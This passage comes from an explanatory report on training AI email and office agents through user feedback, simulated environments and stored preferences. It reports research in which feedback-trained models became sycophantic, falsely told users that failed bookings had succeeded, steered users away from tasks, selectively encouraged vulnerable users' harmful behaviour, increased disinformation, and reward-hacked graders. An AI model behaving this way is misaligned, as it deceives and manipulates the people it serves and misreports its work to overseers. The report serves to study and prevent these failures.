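The goodbyes show how this happened. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because satisfied users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The model learned to end conversations, and it told one user who had just greeted it that it had been nice chatting. The version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained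 without them.

Meta's reward produced too few questions, unlike Composer's, which had produced too many. An email agent trained on hearts might send the office manager a warm note saying that everything is in order, without asking about the lamps. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. That might stop the repeated goodbyes, but it requires a second grader that can recognise a helpful reply.

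### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 25, 2025. The new version praised users excessively and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

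OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the ratings had probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

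An invented example shows how this can happen. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and ratings have 10%, the honest reply wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the weights change to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI couldn't rely on the A/B test to catch this. Its tests of new versions measure thumbs ratings, which of two answers users prefer, and how much people use the product. A model trained partly on ratings will tend to do well in a test that counts ratings. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, reports that a version known internally as HH did best in the test. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

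OpenAI also had staff talk to the model before release, in what it calls a vibe check. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports instead that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Either way, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts.

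By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's written instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for some updates.

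In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI still tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly. That measure alone would not have stopped HH, which did well on it. Many people were attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, users protested, and Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people still used it every day.

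Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the company made several changes at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to suspect the ratings, showing how training on people's preferences can strengthen a small bias towards agreement in the data. But ratings probably aren't the only source. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of sycophancy in models before any such training, although another researcher could not find sycophancy in OpenAI's base models.

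### Models that learn whom to deceive

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how far training on user approval could change a model's behavior. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that was safety-trained and initially behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation positive or negative. Training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the researchers then repeated the process with the updated model.

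In one of the four settings, which is very close to email, a user asks an assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the tool call and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions the error. Over several rounds, the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, or acted as if it had never tried to book.

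In another setting, users described a problem to a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Williams and colleagues first assumed that every user would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and then that only 2% would. In the second case, the model learned to maximise its reward by recognising these users from their descriptions and encouraging their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else the sensible advice they preferred. In some runs the descriptions did not say that these users were gullible, but the model still found cues to tell them apart.

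An average over all users would hardly reveal such a problem. Standard public tests did not reveal it either, since the trained models often scored no worse than the original on sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were not very effective. They mixed examples from safety training into the data, up to 75% of the total, which did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the public tests. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations where the assistant behaved badly. This often helped and stopped the booking assistant from lying about the result, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at detecting.

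The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When the model encouraged a vulnerable user, its reasoning nearly always justified this as for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but caution that the text may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The researchers simulated these users and designed their reactions to be exploitable, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The experiments therefore show what behaviour training on approval can produce, but not how often it occurs in real products. The same behaviour did appear in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The hidden-error case also doesn't require unusually gullible users, since anyone might give a good rating to a booking they believe has succeeded.

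Later research has extended the finding to other kinds of approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and readers of social media:

| What training increased | Gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Share of the vote | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3% |
| Engagement on social media | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6% |

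This happened even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. Their audiences were again simulated, but experiments with real people show that they can rate an adviser well even when its advice is bad. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Ratings might therefore fail to discourage such behaviour, though the study doesn't show that training would produce it, because the advisers were instructed to pursue their objective.

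Malicious users are another risk. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that if a developer trains a model on users' votes, a single ordinary user can change the model's answers to everyone else just by voting responses up or down.

Evidence from real use suggests that the timing of a rating matters as well. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations depending on the kind of harm. Users tended to rate such conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they seemed to have acted on what Claude had told them. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude drafts a confrontational message, which the user sends unchanged and may later regret.

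### What carries over to email

An email agent would learn much more slowly than Composer. Cursor's users usually react within an hour, but the lamp supplier may take three days to answer. If the reward depends on that answer, a training cycle lasts at least 72 hours instead of Composer's five. The developer could update the model more often, but would then be training on reactions to older versions and might overcorrect. However, Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users' feedback will become rarer but clearer, because people will be judging a complete result. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied also suggest that later judgements are more useful than immediate ones.

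A/B tests of an email agent would detect small improvements fairly easily but could miss an increase in rare disasters. Suppose users send 40% of an agent's drafts, and an update raises that share by a relative 2.28%, the same as Composer's gain in lasting edits. By a standard rule of thumb, a test would need about 46,000 drafts in each group to detect the change reliably, and a popular product could collect those quickly. But if one draft in 10,000 reveals something confidential to the wrong person, each group would contain only four or five such drafts, so an update that doubled their number could easily pass the test.

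Mistakes are also harder to reverse with email. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, and a programmer can usually restore old code in seconds, but neither would retrieve a sent email. This is a good reason to limit a newly updated version to writing drafts, and to let it send email automatically only after it has been in use for a while.

The agent's user is often the wrong person to judge what happened. If the agent tells the office manager that it has replied to the supplier when the message failed to send, she may well be pleased, just as the simulated users were with imaginary flights. A developer can remove most of the incentive for such false reports by calculating the reward from the mail server's record and having the harness show her the same record. Developers can also avoid Cursor's mistake with broken tool calls by keeping failed calls in the training data and counting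 them as failures.

Harm to other people is harder to include in the training signal. The supplier's clerk has no rating button, and the manager might like an email that blames the clerk for the four extra lamps. Training on the recipient's response instead carries a different risk: an agent rewarded for quick replies could learn to invent deadlines, much as El and Zou's models learned to deceive customers. An email agent can also read years of its user's correspondence, so it would have far more clues about how to win that person's approval than Williams and colleagues gave their AI therapist.

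Live training is most promising for decisions like the one Tab learned to make, such as whether to offer a draft at all. The user sees the whole suggestion at once and loses only a moment by ignoring it. Live training is poorly suited to deciding whether to accept a bill for 44 lamps, because the manager can approve the draft in seconds, long before anyone finds the mistake.

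## Can simulated offices and simulated users take the place of real ones?

In a simulated office, an agent can accept the bill for 44 lamps without costing anyone money, and the developer can restore the mailbox and run the task again. Developers have put a lot of work into such offices, and several teams have tested whether agents can use what they learn there on real tools. Researchers have also found large differences between simulated users and real people.

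### What a developer gains by leaving users out

GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, which a live user can't supply. A simulation can supply as many as the developer can afford to run. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 64 tasks 16 times each in every training step, using 1,024 separate copies of the practice software at once.

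Simulation also shortens the wait for results. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PARE, a simulated phone in which a developer can schedule events, such as a colleague's reply, for a set time or after another event. Several hours of simulated time pass in minutes. The lamp supplier's reply, which might really take three days, could arrive before the agent's next step.

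Simulation also lets a developer give the agent practice avoiding rare but dangerous mistakes, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person. Every simulated mailbox can hold a confidential file and two contacts with nearly identical names, so the agent can face this risk thousands of times without leaking any real secrets.

The developer also knows the right answer because they wrote the scenario. If it includes the manager's phone call, the grader can treat 44 lamps as correct, while a live system has to infer that from her reaction. An agent also can't use flattery to raise its score when a program grades it by inspecting the mailbox.

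OpenPipe's ART·E learned a narrow email task without live users. Whether the same approach works for a whole office depends on whether simulated tools and people behave like real ones.

### Building the office

Wang and colleagues' system, Agent World Model, has a language model write the apps, data, tasks and graders of a practice environment, starting from a short description of a product such as an online shop. For a mail program, the steps would be:

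1. Write ten tasks that a user might want done. The agent must be able to do them with tools alone, without clicking on anything, and it starts logged in.
2. Design a database with the tables those tasks need, such as messages, contacts and attachments.
3. Fill the database so that every task is possible. The lamp task needs two invoices, two versions of the order and some unrelated mail.
4. Write the tools, which are Python functions that read or change the database.
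5. For each task, write a program that compares the database before and after an attempt.

The system runs the code and returns any error message to the model, which gets up to five attempts to correct it. Wang and colleagues made 1,000 environments this way, with an average of 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code each. But the average environment holds only 129 records, while each of ART·E's mailboxes had at least 5,000 messages. In such a small mailbox, a careless search still finds the invoice, so training does little to teach the agent to search carefully.

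A language model that makes up tasks freely tends to make up easy ones. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that in each of three large open collections of tool-use examples, at least three quarters of the tools could only look things up. In more than 90% of the examples, few if any calls depended on the result of an earlier one. The lamp task is harder, since the agent has to open the invoice to learn the order number, use the number to find the order, and compare the order with the invoice before writing the draft. Shi and colleagues instead rewrote the code of real tool servers as local programs and planned tasks around actions that change something. Their examples average 5.5 tool calls, compared with 1.7 to 2.8 in the other collections.

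Another common fault is a task about something that doesn't exist, such as an email from a contact who isn't in the address book. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) avoid this by looking up what the simulated software contains before writing any requests. They built 20 simulated services, including a calendar and a mail program with an inbox, drafts, threads and labels. A fifth of their requests leave out a detail the agent needs, and another fifth give only the bare minimum. They made about 5% impossible to carry out with the available tools, so that the agent learns to decline.

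PARE simulates a phone filled with contacts, calendar events and email threads. Its developers can add distracting notifications and tools that sometimes fail. A language model plays the phone's owner and can do only what the current screen allows. To send a message, for example, it must open the app, search for the conversation and open it. But the assistant can call any app directly. It watches with read-only tools, much as OpenAI's dots do, and proposes a task, which the simulated owner accepts or rejects. Nathani and colleagues used a language model to draft the 143 test scenarios, then checked each one themselves.

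### Checking the final state

In the lamp task, the grading program could require a single new draft in the supplier's thread, addressed only to the supplier, and nothing new in the sent folder. It could also check that the agent had not moved or deleted any other message. A grader that read only the agent's final answer would miss such changes.

Such checking programs are brittle, however. If a bug in the copied mail program kept a good draft from being saved, the agent would get a 0. Wang and colleagues therefore give GPT-5 the checking program's findings and the full trajectory, and let it decide. A completed task earns 1 and a partly completed one earns 0.1. If the agent makes a badly formatted call, the attempt ends and the agent loses a point.

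To test this grader, the researchers trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters in three ways. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool calls, the model scored 65.9 when trained with the combined grader, 60.0 with the program alone and 55.5 with GPT-5 alone. On a test with real tools, it did slightly worse after training with the program alone than before.

Two language models reviewed 100 of the environments, and one found bugs in 74%, the other in 83%. The first judged that bugs made 14% of the tasks impossible, and the second 11.5%. Wang and colleagues inspected the bugs themselves and traced 44% to unusual inputs that the code did not handle. During training, the environments failed only about 4% of the time.

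### What environments and tasks cost

Barber and Denain asked 18 people who build or use training environments about their work, for an article that the research group Epoch AI published in January 2026. Some worked at leading AI companies, others at younger laboratories or at startups that sell environments. The prices they gave varied widely:

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
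| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the shared price |
| Whole contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |

The $20,000 figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. At these prices, a $20,000 copy of a mail program with 500 tasks at $1,000 each would cost $520,000, most of it for the tasks. Training would cost even more. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, of about $2,400 in computing per task, or $1.2 million for all 500. A developer who saves $500 on a faulty task may therefore waste several times as much on training with it.

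Wang and colleagues paid GPT-5 about $57 to write 100 environments. The gap between that and $20,000 for one website partly reflects quality. One researcher at a laboratory complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful." ("Vibe coding" means letting an AI write software without checking it closely.)

Mathematics and coding came first, but the interviewees saw the fastest growth in enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

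The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, even though models had become less prone to it. In the lamp task, for example, a grader that only searched the drafts folder for the words "four lamps" would give full marks to a draft containing just those two words. One founder said making a grader robust takes "many many iterations".

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, so a person should try it without seeing the answer. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer might replace the task with a harder one.

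People in the business found it easier to hire experts than to manage them and check their work. For instance, contractors may secretly have a language model write the tasks. One researcher said that a good task writer also needs product sense: "You want to know how people are actually using these tools." This remark, from someone who works on simulation, supports the weak claim. Barber and Denain add that companies with their own products, such as Cursor, can build tasks from their users' data.

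### Do the skills carry over to real tools?

The environments described so far are executable, meaning code carries out each tool call. If the agent archives an invoice, the next search finds it in the archive. An environment takes less work to set up if a language model is given descriptions of the tools and generates their replies. The model can imitate software that would be hard to copy, but its later replies may not reflect that the agent archived the invoice. The model also has to run at every step, which slows training.

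Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches using the same tasks and tool descriptions. They trained models in 526 of their environments, on 3,315 tasks, and trained others with GPT-5 inventing the replies. They then tested both on MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers for maps, finance, browsing and web search. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol.)

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, used only 85 executable environments but took more care over each. One agent searches for documentation of real tools, another writes the code, and a third tests it and sends back error reports. Their system also makes the requests vaguer, as people's requests tend to be, for example by replacing an order number with a phrase like "my last order". They tested their model on MCP-Atlas, another set of real tool servers, and tested the one from Agent World Model as well. The results for the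 models with 8 billion parameters were:

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent World Model, executable | MCP-Universe | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Same tasks, invented replies | MCP-Universe | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Agent World Model, executable | MCP-Atlas | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| EnvFactory, executable | MCP-Atlas | 5.2% | 13.8% |

Training in executable environments gave better results on real tools than training with invented replies, but the margin was small. The MCP-Universe scores are consistent with a test of about 180 tasks, which would mean that Agent World Model raised the number its model solved from about 12 to about 20. With a larger model, invented replies raised the score from 8.4% to 10.6%, and the executable version raised it to 12.3%. When Xu and colleagues averaged four benchmarks, the model trained with Agent World Model scored slightly lower than the original model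 (28.7 against 29.2).

EnvFactory's gain is larger, but it came partly from imitation. The model first learned to copy successful attempts, which raised its score to 8.3%, and RL then raised it to 13.8%. The model still failed about six tasks out of seven. All of these models are far smaller than those in products such as Muse or Duet, so the size of the gains may not carry over.

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. It used a language model to generate the replies of nearly 74,000 made-up tools in 6,800 environments, and trained small Qwen models on the results. A model with 4 billion parameters improved from 43.2% to 53.8% on the part of BFCL that the paper describes as using real, working APIs (the interfaces through which programs call a service). On API-Bank, which consists of working imitations of 73 common APIs, its score rose from 76.1%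 to 81.3%.

But Castellani and colleagues did not use RL. They trained their models to imitate a stronger model's attempts. When they checked samples of the invented replies, they found them at least 94% accurate. If each reply has a 94% chance of being right, ten in a row will all be right only 54% of the time. These errors may not do much harm to a model that imitates sensible attempts. RL is riskier because it trains the agent to repeat any mistake that leads to a reward. If the invented mail program reports that a message to a misspelt address has arrived, the agent has no reason to check addresses.

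Abdelaziz and colleagues found that training a model only by imitation can make it worse. They trained four small models with RL on their 20 simulated services and compared them with models that had only imitated the same examples. On τ²-bench, in which the agent serves the customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, imitation lowered the scores of three of the four models, one of them from 25.8 to 11.5. RL raised all four scores, by 3.5 to 6.8 points. On multi-step tool calls in BFCL, the gains from RL ranged from almost nothing to 10.2 points. The researchers wrote the services, which they call "live", and reset them for each attempt, so these results don't show how well the models would work with a real mail provider.

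### More offices or better tasks?

EnvFactory did better on real tools than Agent World Model with about a sixth as many environments, so the number of environments can't be what matters most. *BehaviorPilot* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Its system goes through published trajectories and picks out 100 recurring patterns of tool use, such as carrying a result from one call to the next or recovering from an error. It then writes tasks that call for particular patterns.

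A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 30.0 on τ²-bench before training and 44.8 after training on 4,000 such tasks in 100 environments. Training it instead on 16,000 tasks that ignored these patterns, in 400 environments, lowered its score to 24.3. After more tasks on the patterns it most often got wrong, followed by RL, the model averaged 40.6 across three benchmarks. In the same comparison, EnvFactory's model averaged 30.8, Agent World Model's 28.0 and the original model 27.8. An earlier model trained on invented replies averaged only 15.2. It beat the original on τ²-bench but failed almost completely at the multi-step calls in BFCL.

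The "behaviours" in Huang and colleagues' work are those of agents, and the trajectories came from public collections rather than a product's users. So BehaviorPilot does not show that records of real use improve synthetic tasks, though it does show that choosing the right tasks can help more than quadrupling their number. A developer could apply the same method to failures that users report, which is the kind of use the weak claim is about.

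### The simulated customer is too easy

A language model plays the customer in τ²-bench, as in much of the training described above. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how well such models stand in for people. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version with an airline and a shop, and then had 31 language models play the customers in the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

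With real people, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time. With most of the general-purpose models it did better, and with some it reached almost 78%. GPT-4o's messages show why:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tend to give their name, email address, order number and date of purchase all at once, while a real customer might write only that she needs help with a return. Real customers get annoyed when the agent makes a mistake, but simulated ones often politely try something else. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for agents.

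They also combined six measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into a score out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people, compared with one another, scored 92.7. Newer and more capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. In a small trial, instructions based on the study's findings about how people differ from simulators made some of a model's habits more lifelike but lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

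In the lamp task, a simulated manager who knows about the phone call would probably mention it in her first message, so the agent would never have to ask. If it did ask, she would always answer promptly and politely, and the agent might learn that asking has no downside. Cursor's Composer picked up a similar habit of asking questions when part of its reward made them safer than edits.

Zhou and colleagues' results also cast doubt on graders that check only the final state. Among the attempts τ-bench's grading program had marked as failures, people judged 70.6% successful. Among those it had marked as passes, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The people may often have been wrong, since they were acting out errands that weren't their own and couldn't see the shop's database. Later audits also found errors in the benchmark's tasks and grading. But if a developer trains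 an agent to pass a grading program like this, users will often disagree with the program's verdict on whether the job is done.

Language models were also poor substitutes for people's opinions. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, and its answers indicated more willingness to use the agent again.

### Training on real people's words

These results are from tests, and an agent might still learn something useful by training with an unrealistic user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training copies of a small chat model with RL, changing only the simulated user each copy practised with. The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to act like a user. The most realistic was trained to write like one on people's messages from WildChat, a large collection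 of real conversations with older ChatGPT models.

Suh and colleagues then had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two of the models side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. They also ran a larger comparison on WildBench, a test based on real requests, with language models as judges. Each figure shows how often the trained model beat the untrained one:

| Simulated user in training | Judged by people | On WildBench |
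|---|---|---|
| Acting on instructions | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Acting, after a real opening message | – | 59.9% |
| Acting, with a personality to play | – | 61.3% |
| Trained on real users' messages | 58.1% | 68.4% |

People could not tell the model trained with the simplest simulator from one without any such training. But when tested with that same simulator, the model's score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 after training, so a developer who tested it only in simulation would have thought the training was a great success.

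A larger language model was not significantly better at playing the user. A larger simulator did help when it had learned from real messages, and the chat model then beat the untrained version 75% of the time on WildBench. The realistic simulator made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where answers are usually right or wrong. It made the most difference in creative writing, role play and editing, and drafting an email to a supplier is more like editing than mathematics.

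The experiment involved no tools, and Suh and colleagues avoided tasks such as rewriting personal emails because they didn't want participants to reveal private details. The evidence on such simulators is less encouraging for agent tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested 31 models, including four small ones that other researchers had trained to imitate users or behave like people, and none of the four scored above 67.2. One, UserLM-8B, had also learned from WildChat, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the small models' trouble following complicated instructions about whom to play. Training on messages to a chatbot may also prepare a model poorly for playing an airline passenger. To simulate an office manager, a developer would probably need a larger model and records of people directing an agent at work.

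Both studies support the view of Cursor's engineers that people are harder to simulate than computers. Developers can usually reproduce and fix a bug in a copied mail program, but a simulated manager who is too helpful causes no error message and raises the agent's scores.

Cursor trained with live users, but Suh and colleagues improved their chat model without any. Their model practised with a simulator that had learned from conversations held between April 2023 and May 2024. It also did best with a second simulator, which had learned from conversations with different AI models in a different period, scoring 82.8 against 76.8 for the next best model. Records of real use can therefore improve training long after the conversations ended, which supports the weak claim and counts against the strong one.

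Someone still has to collect the records, and they may go out of date. Suh and colleagues warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the model it trains changes its behaviour. People who let an agent send their email probably write to it differently from how they wrote to a chatbot in 2023.

No record of use would have contained the manager's phone call before she mentioned it. But from a large collection of corrections like hers, a developer could learn how often people leave out something important and how they eventually bring it up. The developer could then give the simulated manager a fact to withhold until the agent asks, and reward the agent for asking before it disputes the bill.

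## Can an assistant learn its user's preferences without being retrained?

Practice with a simulated manager can teach an agent to ask before it disputes a bill, but it can't teach the agent that the real manager likes short replies to suppliers and hates exclamation marks. Another user may want long, cheerful replies. Because both users share the same model weights, training those weights on the manager's preferences would help her and annoy the other user. One answer is to leave the shared weights alone and store such feedback in the assistant's memory, as text that the model reads before it writes.

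Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, argue for this mainly on grounds of cost. Every change to the weights takes training infrastructure, may damage other skills, and calls for new safety tests. A stored note takes effect at the next request. For the manager, the process would have four steps:

1. The agent drafts "Hi there! Thanks so much for the invoice!" and she cuts it to "Thanks for the invoice." The software saves both versions and notes that the email was to a supplier.
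2. A language model compares the versions and writes a rule that would explain the change: "Short replies to suppliers, no exclamation marks."
3. When the agent next writes to a supplier, the software finds the rule and adds it to the model's instructions.
4. The manager can open her list of rules and correct or delete this one.

Training offers nothing like the last step, because nobody can find one person's taste among billions of weights and remove it.

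### Learning from edits

The idea goes back to *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). Its method, CIPHER, represents each new request as a list of numbers and finds the past requests with the most similar numbers. GPT-4 merges the rules inferred from those requests into one, which the agent follows. If the user then edits the draft substantially, GPT-4 infers a new rule from the edits. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER saves the rule it just used, because GPT-4 might otherwise infer from an untouched draft that the user has no preferences.

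The cost of an edit is the smallest number of tokens that the user must insert, delete or replace. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the manager's edit above costs six. She deletes "Hi", "there", "so", "much" and the first exclamation mark, and replaces the last one with a full stop.

In one test, the agent wrote 200 emails from notes. GPT-4 played a user with a different preference for each of four kinds of email. Messages to friends had to be informal, for example, while reports to superiors needed a professional greeting. The agent had to work out which preference applied:

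| What the agent used | Average edit per email, in tokens |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier emails | 156 |
| One rule for every email | 123–134 |
| Five similar past edits, without a rule | 155–162 |
| Rules from five similar emails (CIPHER) | 42–50 |
| The user's true preference | 9 |

The best version of CIPHER reduced editing by 73% on email. Showing the model past edits barely reduced editing unless GPT-4 first turned them into a rule. The rule also had to fit the context. In a second test, on summaries, an agent that applied the same rule to every document produced summaries that needed more editing than those of an agent that learned nothing.

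The simulated user always edited according to a fixed preference, but real people's edits are much less consistent. Gao and colleagues also had people review the summaries, but told them which preference to apply. The reviewers left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% for an agent that knew the preference in advance.

### Learning from behaviour on a computer or phone

Newer assistants can learn from more than edits. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the screen and decides when to offer help. It counts a suggestion as well timed if the user accepts it and badly timed if the user rejects it. With only these signals, Coco could avoid rejection by never offering anything. To prevent this, the model also looks back for moments when the user got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help,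 and counts its earlier silence as a mistake. It then rewrites its own instructions.

Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers counted a thumbs-up as a hit, a thumbs-down or dismissal as a false alarm, and a direct request while Coco was silent as a miss. They combined these into a score known as F1:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Three hits, three false alarms and three misses would give 0.5, so Coco was still often wrong. Everyone had the version that learns, so some of the rise may have come from people getting used to Coco.

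On one researcher's computer, the instructions became more specific over the week. By the second day, Coco had learned to offer help when the word "TODO" was on the screen. By the fifth, it offered help only if the researcher was filling in the gap and not just scrolling past, a preference few people would think to write down.

Shao and colleagues also used simulated users to compare rewriting the assistant's instructions with training a small add-on to the model's weights. With one model, new instructions raised F1 from 0.19 to 0.48, and the add-on raised it to 0.46. With another, the add-on did slightly better. Feedback about when to help therefore doesn't have to go into the weights, but Coco's results don't cover feedback about how to write. The researchers want users to be able to inspect, correct and reset what such an assistant has learned.

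A log of a user's past behaviour is less useful to an agent that doesn't notice what the log leaves out. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on a simulated phone with 23 apps. For a vague request such as ordering lunch, the agent could read a log of the user's past actions and ask a simulated user questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model overall, completed 94% of easy and 71% of hard tasks with explicit instructions, but only 44% of those that depended on the user's preferences.

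Chen and colleagues attribute two thirds of one model's failures on preference tasks to asking too few questions, and only 2% to getting the preference wrong. But asking more questions isn't enough, since Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many and did worse. An agent has to recognise which gap in its knowledge of the user matters and then act on the answer, and it won't learn to do that from a longer log.

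### When a stored preference does not help

A rule in storage is useless if the software doesn't find it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, simulated four users, based on characters from two television comedies, over 99 sessions each. The users had preferences about matters such as tone and whether the agent should ask before acting, and showed them only by how they reacted. The agent then had to choose the right way to behave:

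| Memory | Right choice |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Three systems that search stored memories | 49.9–50.0% |
| One file of notes that the model reads in full | 59.2% |
| The right preference, supplied directly | 96–100% |

Random guessing would score 45.2%. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted. One system's search returned the reminder but not the objection, and the agent chose to keep sending reminders. Searches tend to return what an earlier task was about, and the user's complaint about how the agent did it may share few words with the new request.

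The file of notes worked poorly for users who wanted different treatment at work and at home. Agents with the file got both right 14% of the time, compared with 22% for agents with no memory, and they often applied a rule from one setting in the other.

When Li and colleagues supplied the preference directly, the models nearly always chose the right setting but did not always follow it in their replies. One model chose to hide its reasoning, then added a section headed "Why that day:" with three reasons. For the five hardest settings, which included brevity, only 60% of the replies followed the model's choice.

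Rules applied too broadly are especially awkward in email, because someone else reads the result. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave models a user's stored preferences and asked them to write formal messages to people such as tax officials and loan officers. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. One loan application began "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Telling the models to use only suitable preferences cut these rates to 22% and 13%, with little drop in their use of suitable ones.

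Newer models still have this problem. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on pairs of situations where a user's preference should affect only one of the two answers. The models applied it to both answers 71% to 92% of the time and got both right in at most 18% of pairs. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee from a list of replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. Testing an email agent only on picking the right draft could therefore make it look more tactful than it is.

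*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes the same risk for skills. If all tasks share one memory, a rule an agent learned from one kind of programming error can end up in its instructions for another kind.

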